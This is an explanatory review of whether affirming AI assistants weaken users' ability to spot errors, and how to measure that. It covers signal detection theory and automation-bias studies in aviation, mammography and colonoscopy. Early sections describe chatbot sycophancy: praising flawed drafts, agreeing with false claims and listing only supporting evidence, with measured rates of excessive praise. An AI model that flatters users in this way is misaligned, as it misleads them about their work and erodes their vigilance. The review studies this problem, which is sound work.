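# Does affirming AI assistance erode users' ability to detect errors, and how could it be measured?

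## What a loss of error detection is, and what can be mistaken for it

Many people now show their work to an AI assistant before they show it to a colleague. An analyst at an insurance company, for example, might paste each draft of a weekly memo on claims costs into a chatbot for comment. The chatbot nearly always compliments the draft first, then rewords it lightly. Most of the drafts are sound, but a few contain a growth rate that starts from the wrong year or a conclusion that the figures don't support, and the chatbot praises those just as warmly.

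After a year of this, the company switches the chatbot off and gives the analyst a colleague's memo with twenty seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose so that the total is known. Does she find fewer than she would have a year earlier? Error detection here means noticing a mistake in a piece of work, a judgment or an image unprompted, and the worry is that constant approval weakens this ability. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, predicts roughly that but offers no data. It argues that repeated uncritical praise inflates people's view of their own ability and dulls their awareness of their mistakes. If the analyst does find fewer errors, the harder question is whether she has become worse at seeing them or has changed in some other way that produces the same score.

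### Three forms of affirmation

An affirming assistant is an AI assistant that agrees with, praises or supports the user's views or work whether or not they deserve it. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and chatbots often show it. Praising a good draft is harmless enough, but if an assistant praises good and bad drafts alike, the user cannot tell from the praise which are good.

One form of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that agrees, although it would otherwise have answered 6. Cases like this are easy to study because they have a right answer.

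Praising poor work is different from agreeing with the user. A model can flatter someone while disagreeing, or agree without flattery, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*. They call praise excessive when it goes beyond what the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability warrant, so praise for solving a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By their measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise. Newer models have since replaced both, so the differences between subjects are probably more informative than the overall rates. Sonnet's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Excessive praise was most common on questions without an answer key, where users have the least to check it against.

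The last form, supplying only the supporting evidence, can consist entirely of true sentences, in which case checking the reply line by line finds no errors. For example, the analyst says she expects claims costs to fall and asks for the chatbot's view. The chatbot lists four true reasons why they might fall and none why they might rise. Du and colleagues observe that flattery between people often works by leaving out faults, and they acknowledge that a sycophantic AI reply may be factually accurate.

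### Complacency, automation bias and lost skill

Researchers who study pilots, plant operators and doctors have names for several ways an aid can lead to missed errors. One is complacency, which means checking less carefully because an aid is present and usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, reports that most definitions involve a person monitoring an automated system less often than the task requires, with worse performance as a result.

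Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, the first is a commission error and the second an omission error. The analyst makes an omission error if she misses the wrong base year because the chatbot did not flag it, and a commission error if she accepts the chatbot's "correction" of a figure that was right. Complacency and automation bias overlap a good deal, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that attention plays a central part in both.

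Unlike those two terms, deskilling means that a person has lost an ability they once had, through lack of use. The loss shows even when they try hard without the aid. "Never-skilling" means that a beginner never acquires the ability, because the AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing these two risks together with a third, "mis-skilling", in which a person absorbs an aid's errors and acquires a distorted skill. Affirmation could contribute to mis-skilling. An analyst who calculates growth from the wrong year, and is complimented for it every week, may come to think the method is correct. She would then miss the same mistake in a colleague's memo even while paying full attention.

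Deskilling and never-skilling can look identical at the end of a study. Only a test taken before the user had AI can distinguish them, and a junior analyst who had the chatbot from her first day may not have taken one.

### Why performance with the aid on settles little

Suppose the analyst, using the chatbot, catches fifteen of the twenty seeded errors. She may have missed the other five because she didn't look closely (complacency), or because she noticed something odd but let it go when the chatbot approved (automation bias). She may also have lost the ability to detect such errors, or never had it. Her score would be fifteen in all four cases. If the chatbot finds some of the errors counted as hers, her score could even rise while her own ability declines.

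*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes a person's immediate output with AI from the change in what they can do alone. That change can't be inferred from the output, so measuring it requires testing people without AI both before and after the period of use. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated their later performance without it.

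A drop in users' scores when the AI is removed measures how much the AI was helping, and does not by itself show that they have become worse at detecting errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for studying people who check factual claims with AI, gives a hypothetical example. People who practised with AI later score 70% without it, as do people who practised without AI, while people who had no extra practice score 60%. The AI adds 20 points when available, so people who practised with it lose 20 points when it is removed. They still do as well as those who practised without it and better than those who had no extra practice.

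### Sensitivity and criterion

Even a proper unassisted test is ambiguous if it counts only the errors caught. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, addresses this ambiguity. It models a reviewer as gathering evidence that an item is faulty and objecting when the evidence passes a threshold. Sound items also produce some of this evidence, since correct figures sometimes look odd, so the distributions of evidence for sound and faulty items overlap.

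Two proportions go into the calculation. The hit rate H is the share of faulty items to which the reviewer objects. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items to which she objects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Then, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

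c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. It measures how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how readily she objects. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the distributions. A higher criterion means she needs more evidence before she calls something an error, so she raises fewer objections, both right and wrong.

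Suppose that before the year with the chatbot, the analyst caught 80% of errors and objected to 20% of sound items (false alarms). After it, she caught only 65% of errors. The table shows two possible false-alarm rates for her after that year.

| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After, version A | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| After, version B | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 |

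In version A, she can tell errors from correct output as well as before but objects less often. In version B, she raises as many false alarms as before but catches fewer errors, so her ability to tell the two apart has declined. Reporting only the fall from 80% to 65% would not show which had occurred.

The difference affects how a manager could fix the problem. Suppose a year's output is 1,000 figures, 100 of them wrong. Before, the analyst challenged 260 figures and was right about 80, or 31% of the time. In version A she challenges 155 and is right 42% of the time, so her colleagues might well think her judgment had improved. In version B she challenges 245 and is right 27% of the time. In both versions she misses 35 wrong figures, up from 20. A manager could plausibly fix version A by asking her to challenge more figures. In version B, doing so would catch more errors but also raise more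 false alarms, and it would not restore her lost ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones.

The criterion, c, also rises a little in version B, although the analyst is no more reluctant to challenge a sound figure than before. This is because c is defined relative to the midpoint between the distributions for sound and faulty items. When faulty items come to look more like sound ones, that midpoint moves below the analyst's unchanged threshold. A change in c should therefore be interpreted together with d′.

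The interpretation of c also depends on what a study counts as the signal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for declaring that a theme was present in a word puzzle, with no detectable difference in sensitivity or overall accuracy between the groups. The signal in that study was the theme. When the signal is an error, as in the analyst's case, approval that makes someone readier to accept the work raises c. Small tests can also mislead, because with only twenty sound items, the whole contrast between versions A and B is four false alarms against two.

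### Rival explanations of a decline

A lower unassisted score after a period with AI can have at least five causes other than deskilling, and a study has to rule them out before anyone can conclude that users have lost a skill.

The simplest alternative explanation is reduced effort. Someone used to a chatbot may find checking by hand tedious, and skim. Skimming lowers d′ just as lost skill would, so version B alone does not prove deskilling. To tell the two apart, researchers can pay participants for correct decisions and record how long they take. They can also test again after a washout, a period without the aid, because a drop that disappears within days is poor evidence of a lasting loss.

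A changed criterion explains version A, and detecting that change requires a test with sound items as well as faulty ones.

If the second test is harder than the first, people can seem to have become worse at detecting errors when they haven't. This is a particular risk outside the laboratory, where nobody chooses the cases. Endoscopists' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell after AI arrived in their clinics, but Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists changes in the mix of patients and trends over time among the possible reasons. For experiments, Trattner recommends rotating matched sets of items between people, so that some people see first the set that others see last.

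Practice normally raises scores, but it can hide a loss of error detection or create the appearance of one. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants who requested no AI help improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects a minute between the opening and closing tests of a single session. Gains of that size can hide a loss. They can also create the appearance of one, because a comparison group that works unaided for the whole study gets more practice at exactly what the final test measures. The AI group may then fall behind the comparison group and still be better than it was at the start.

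Outside AI use can also be mistaken for a loss of error detection. Fan cites data from an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. An analyst who takes the first test at home with a chatbot open, and the second in a supervised room, will seem to have lost an ability, even though the first test didn't measure what she could do alone. If members of a "no AI" group quietly use AI at work, they shrink the difference between groups that the study was designed to find.

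### Affirmation and assistance as such

Comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't mixes the effects of assistance and affirmation. Assistance takes over part of the work, often including some of the checking, so users get less practice. Affirmation changes the feedback users get on the work they still do themselves. Separating the two effects takes at least three groups: one with an affirming assistant, one with an equally capable but candid assistant that objects when the work is faulty, and one without AI. Comparing the candid-assistant group with the no-AI group estimates the effect of candid assistance, and comparing the two assistant groups estimates the effect of affirmation.

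It is unclear whether a candid or an affirming assistant would do more to weaken the analyst's ability to detect errors. A candid assistant that catches the wrong base year every week does the detecting for her, and if skills fade through disuse, this would weaken her skill more. But each objection also shows her a mistake she missed, and she may learn from it. An affirming assistant leaves all the detecting to her, and whether she still looks for errors depends on how much she believes its compliments.

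Affirmation can more directly affect her criterion and her calibration, the match between how confident she is and how often she is right. If every draft earns praise, she has some reason to think that faults are rare, and a reviewer who expects few faults sensibly demands more evidence before objecting. In signal detection theory, the best criterion for someone who minds missed errors and false alarms equally is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, where p is the share of items that she believes to be faulty. With d′ at 1.68, a belief that half of them are faulty gives c = 0, and a belief that 32% are gives c = 0.45. A year of compliments could therefore produce version A in full, with her skill intact, just by moving her estimate from a half to about a third. Mis-skilling would instead lower d′ only for the kinds of mistake that the chatbot had approved.

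## Errors missed while a decision aid is switched on

Since long before chatbots, researchers have studied how far people trust an aid's approval. They give people an aid that usually works, make it fail without warning, and count how many of the failures people notice.

### Watching gauges in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges.

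*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the task used in a matching experiment with 24 adults. Participants monitored four gauges, each with a pointer that wobbled around the centre. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifted away from the centre. Normally an automated routine detected the shift, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press the right key. The green light wrongly signalled that all was well, much as a compliment on a faulty draft does.

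In the constant-reliability condition, the routine caught 14 of 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block for half of the participants and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants to concentrate on steering and fuel but also to supervise the routine, since it was not completely reliable.

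The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people with the variable routine caught significantly more of its failures, and the gap widened with time. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate with the constant routine stayed low. The 1993 experiments produced the same pattern after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task in those experiments, people detected failures very efficiently with either routine. So they could see the shifted pointers, but missed them when they had other tasks and a routine that always behaved the same way.

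The level of reliability seemed to matter much less than its constancy. In the 1992 experiment, people whose routine missed 7 faults in 16 were no more watchful than people whose routine missed 2, although subgroups this small could hide a modest difference. Over the 100 minutes with the routine on, the first group had 70 failures to learn from and the second had 20. People with the variable routine had 45, and they did best. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted an effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindsets that form when a person first meets a device and harden when it keeps behaving the same way. A chatbot that compliments every draft is about as constant as an aid can be. If the result carries over from gauges to prose, which these experiments did not test, uniform praise would be a bad way to keep a user alert.

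### Manual spells and training with failures

One remedy is to hand the task back to the person for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a similar simulation over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the routine resumed. In a second group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard took over. Control groups had the routine on throughout.

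All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures once the automated routine was back on. The manual period may have refreshed their skill at reading the gauges, or it may have reminded them to check the gauges. The design can't distinguish these explanations, but the second seems more likely, given how well people detected failures when they had nothing else to do.

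The other remedy is to let trainees see the aid fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check all of this against the system's readings, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The clicks provided a direct record of how much each student checked, which the cockpit experiments lacked.

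All the students were warned that the aid might fail. For half of them, it never failed during training. For the other half, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew about these misses. The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

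When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. The second group had also checked more in the quiet periods, making about 19 clicks a minute versus 14. The warning alone evidently did little, which fits the conclusions of the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

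However, the training had a narrow effect. It did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them did, in nearly equal numbers from the two groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which trainees had instead encountered wrong diagnoses. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. People seem to judge an aid's reliability separately for each job it does. By analogy, an analyst who catches her chatbot inventing a source may become more wary of its facts without becoming more wary of its praise.

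About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed it. The others had looked at all of those readings and followed the diagnosis anyway, so more checking would not have helped them.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain a cancer. If it marks nothing, the person reading the mammogram has to decide what that means.

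A British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found that computer-aided detection (CAD) software made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy on mammograms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how readers performed when the software was wrong, which an average can hide. They gave 20 readers from that trial 60 new cases, half of them with cancer. The software had marked the right spot in 10 of the cancers, only wrong spots in 11, and nothing in 9. The readers did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

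The table gives the share of correct decisions, which meant recalling a woman with cancer for further tests or not recalling a woman without it.

| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

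The difficulty of the cases does not explain the difference between the columns, and cancers that no one could have seen cannot explain all of it. Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers knowing where each one was, and based on their judgments the researchers set aside six as probably invisible. On the remaining unmarked cancers, readers with the software were right 33% of the time and readers without it 54%. The comparison is weaker because the second group was added later, so readers were not randomly assigned to read with or without the software. The two groups had similar experience and qualifications, but they may have differed in other ways.

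Because the table includes normal films, it allows a rough calculation of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). On unmarked films, readers with the software recalled 21% of the cancers and 6% of the normal cases, while readers without it recalled 46% and 12%. Pooled across readers, these figures give a d′ of 0.75 with the software and 1.07 without it, and a c of 1.18 and 0.64. Leaving out the probably invisible cancers changes d′ to 1.11 and 1.28, and c to 1.00 and 0.54. This about halves the difference in sensitivity but changes the difference in criterion little. Pooling readers is crude, and five cancers are very few. Still, the result looks more like version A of the analyst's decline than version B, because readers with the software seem to have needed more evidence to recall a woman when her films were unmarked.

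Alberdi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Readers may have stopped searching sooner on films without marks, or they may have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that something ambiguous was harmless. The readers had been told to look at the film in the normal way before looking at the software's output. If a reader did so and had a slight doubt, the blank printout then amounted to agreement that nothing was wrong. Of the experiments in which the aid stays on, this one probably most resembles using an affirming assistant.

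The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, against roughly a third in the earlier trial, but few of the readers seem to have noticed the difference. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

A newer study avoids the problem of comparing different readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 report from a radiology news site, describes an experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with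 it. The readers also recalled fewer of the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, which again suggests that they needed stronger evidence to recall a case.

Readers' eye movements changed little on the cancers that the AI missed. They made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and the fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These measures fell by about 6% and 4%, while detection fell by nearly half. Readers may therefore have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them. This can't be confirmed from the averages, since a reader could make the usual number of fixations without ever looking at the tumour.

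### Wrong scores and wrong diagnoses

An aid can also give a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Every mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

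Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 79.7% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of those with a wrong one. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was correct but differed much more when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger.

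The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their scores with right advice and with wrong advice, and right advice presumably lifted their scores above what they would have managed alone. Without a round of unaided reading, we can't tell how much of the gap is help from right advice and how much is harm from wrong advice. Sánchez adds that a tool in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these ratings.

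Users can also defer to an aid after reading a case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast imaging simulation, trainee radiologists rated images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When trainees rated an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. Recording only the final decision would have made these cases look like failures to notice the error.

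Physicians face the same difficulty when they use language models on written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, to receive either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those given the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that physicians can still be misled after training, but not whether the training helped.

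The effect may not have much to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

All these doctors received an answer from a decision aid, whereas an affirming assistant endorses an answer the user already has. These experiments don't show whether that is more or less harmful. It could be more harmful because no disagreement prompts the user to look again, or less harmful because a user who starts with the right answer isn't led to abandon it.

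### How quickly detection comes back

A few of the cockpit and spacecraft results bear on whether people keep missing faults after the aid is switched off. In the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues shut the routine off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the constant routine began to catch more faults, but still fewer than people who had worked with the variable one. Some effect of the constant routine therefore persisted, perhaps only a habit of looking elsewhere, but 20 minutes is too short to tell whether it would have worn off.

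A second experiment in the same report found no such effect. Another 24 people did ten minutes of manual control, ten minutes with one of the tasks automated, and ten more minutes of manual control. They repeated this cycle four times, and their manual performance was not significantly worse after automation than before it.

The spacecraft students recovered even faster. Among those who had only heard the warning, omission errors fell from 80% at the first fault the aid missed to 22% at the second, which came three faults later. Nobody relearns a lost skill that quickly, so the students must have mostly started paying attention again. Their loss was therefore complacency rather than deskilling, since one surprise largely reversed it.

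This is weak reassurance about longer use. The participants in these simulations had practised for a few hours at most and then used the aid for an hour or two, so they had little skill to lose and little time to lose it. The mammogram readers had built up their skills over years, but the researchers did not retest them without the software after a long period of using it. In Chen's experiment, the unaided reading came first. These designs show that people check less, or defer more, while an aid is on, but they would give the same results whether or not the readers' own ability was slowly declining.

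### When checking less is rational

Someone whose aid is usually right should check it less, since checking takes time from other work. Alberdi and colleagues raise this point about the film readers in their study. The software put so many needless marks on normal films that the absence of marks may have been the most informative part of its output, and it was reasonable for readers to use that information.

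A small calculation shows when the argument holds. Let q be the chance that an item is wrong even though the aid has passed it, s the chance that a check would find the error, L the cost of an error that gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

q × s × L > k

Of the analyst's 1,000 figures, 100 are wrong. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to fix. Without an aid, q is 10%, so a check saves eight minutes of rework on average and is worth doing. A candid assistant then flags 90 of the wrong figures and none of the correct ones. Of the 910 figures it passes, 10 are wrong, so q falls to about 1.1% and a check saves less than a minute of rework on average. She is then right not to check those figures. If an experimenter slipped an error into them and she missed it, that would not show that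 she had been foolish to skip the check.

An assistant that approves everything leaves q at 10%, because its approval carries no information. A check is still worth eight minutes, and skipping it is a mistake however often the assistant has been right. The mistake is easy to make because most of the figures are sound, so most of the approvals will be deserved. For an assistant that rejects some wrong figures, the value of a check depends on how many it still approves. If it approves every sound figure and 60% of the wrong ones, q is 6.25% and a check saves five minutes. On these numbers, she could reasonably stop checking only if it approved fewer than about 35% of the wrong figures.

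The mammogram readers had fairly good reason to assume that unmarked films were normal. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, the software had left one or two cancers unmarked along with six to eleven normal films, so at most a quarter of the unmarked films contained a cancer. In the new set, a third did, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers about the change. In ordinary screening, cancers are so rare that an unmarked film is almost certainly normal. Relying on AI can also be beneficial overall, if it helps readers find more cancers than it causes them to miss. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which this was the case. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with the AI.

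Relying on the aid is harder to excuse in the cockpit task, because a routine that misses 7 of 16 faults does not warrant much trust. People with the constant routine caught far fewer of the failures than people with the variable routine, and they steered and managed fuel no better. If they neglected the gauges to save effort for those other tasks, it did not help.

Even where q is low, the user needs feedback to know that it is low and to notice if it rises. The mammogram readers did not get that feedback, and the analyst will not get it from a chatbot that praises all her drafts. The inequality also counts only the one error that each check might find. If skills fade without practice, every skipped check also slightly weakens the user's ability to work when the aid is unavailable, and someone who decides item by item will tend to overlook that loss.

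## Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Several teams have measured how well doctors find precancerous growths in the colon without AI after a period of using it, and the results seem to conflict. In Poland, doctors working without AI found growths in fewer patients than they had before they began using it. Doctors in Japan showed no such decline over three years, and doctors in Norway performed about as well after the AI was removed as they had before using it.

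The software in these studies points out growths that the doctor may have overlooked, as a candid assistant would, rather than affirming the doctor's judgment. The studies therefore provide evidence about the effects of disuse, not praise.

### What the software marks and what clinics count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then inspects the lining on a monitor while drawing the tube back. The doctor looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a neural network recognises the shape and structure of polyps and draws a green box around each suspicious area as it appears. The doctor then decides whether the area is a polyp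 and whether to remove it.

A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to Orzeszko and colleagues. Some never appear on the screen because the shape of the bowel hides them. Others appear, but the doctor doesn't recognise them. The AI's green box can help only with these.

Clinics judge how well a doctor finds adenomas by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. They cannot calculate the share of adenomas found because nobody knows how many a patient has. Guidelines recommend an ADR of at least 25%, and a higher rate predicts fewer cancers in the years after the examination.

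The ADR is a rough measure of skill. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor, since older people and men have more adenomas. A doctor who finds one adenoma and misses four in the same patient scores as well as one who finds all five. The ADR also leaves out false alarms, so a fall could reflect lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. The criterion probably matters here, because the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) found that doctors using the software also remove 11–39% more polyps that turn out not to be precancerous.

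### The decline in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported the Polish result in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres had introduced AI detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on doctors used it only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors were still using it on other days.

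*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a critical summary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. According to the summary, the study excluded pregnant patients, patients who could not have a biopsy because of anticoagulants or a clotting disorder, and patients with inflammatory bowel disease, an earlier bowel resection or a referral for a known growth. It also excluded examinations done without a high-definition camera.

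The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69).

Two other measures did not fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. This was about the same proportion as the fall in ADR, and it narrowly missed significance (P = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the 95% confidence interval allows for a fall of almost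 half. These results are therefore only weak evidence against a loss of skill, though they don't confirm one.

### Could the patients or the workload explain it?

Between the two periods, the share of patients who were women fell from 62% to 55%, and the share who had sedation rose from 77% to 82%. Although critics have cited these changes as a reason for doubt, the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.73, and adjustment made the apparent decline slightly larger.

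Only a very large difference in patients' ages could account for the result. In the Polish data, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients. If half the patients were 60 or over in the first period, that share would have had to fall to about a quarter in the second to produce the whole decline, and Budzyń and colleagues would have noticed that. The reasons for the examinations were also similar in the two periods.

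Changes in working conditions are a more serious rival explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after clinics introduced the software. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The study also ran from September to March, so it compared autumn with winter. It had no comparison group of clinics without AI.

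Zhou adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the colon while withdrawing the camera. The doctors could have started withdrawing it faster because of a heavier schedule or a habit of relying on the green boxes, without becoming worse at recognising an adenoma. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

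Chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline (P = 0.009), but it may have exaggerated the size. With samples of this size, a fall had to be about 4.5 percentage points or more to be statistically significant, so the study would have detected a true fall of three points only if chance had made it look bigger. There were also too few colonoscopies per doctor to show which doctors got worse. Each performed about 34 without AI in the second period, so the decline came to two patients for a typical doctor.

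Some readers accept the decline but interpret it differently. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort. With software detecting polyps, they might scan each image less closely and spend more time exposing hidden parts of the colon or judging which growths matter. Such a shift would be harmless until the software was off. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the software was on, and they infer that doctors wait for a box to appear instead of searching.

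In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials must establish whether the effect is real. They also repeat their paper's suggestion that randomised trials of the software may exaggerate its benefit. These trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI, and if the same doctors perform both, using AI may have weakened their unaided performance.

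Trials could be greatly exaggerating the software's benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. If the unaided rate had already fallen by the same proportion as in Poland, it would have been about 46.5% before any exposure to AI, and the software would have added nothing. This is an extreme case, since many doctors in those trials may have had little exposure to AI. Zhou notes that finding out would require examining each trial's design.

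### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Of 18,962 patients, the researchers excluded about 70%, including emergency cases, patients with known polyps and anyone examined by a novice. They then paired patients with similar characteristics, one from each kind of room, which left 2,356 pairs. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

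To follow performance over time, they used cumulative-sum analysis, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far a doctor is above or below a target. In its simplest form, the total after n colonoscopies is

Sₙ = (x₁ − p₀) + (x₂ − p₀) + … + (xₙ − p₀)

where x is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma and 0 if not, and p₀ is the target rate. With a target of 25%, each colonoscopy with an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one without subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 15 of 50 patients gains 2.5 points, and one who finds them in 10 loses 2.5. On a graph, the slope of the line shows how the doctor is doing now, while its height also reflects everything that came before. A doctor whose skill is fading will have a line that flattens and then turns down, even if the total is still high.

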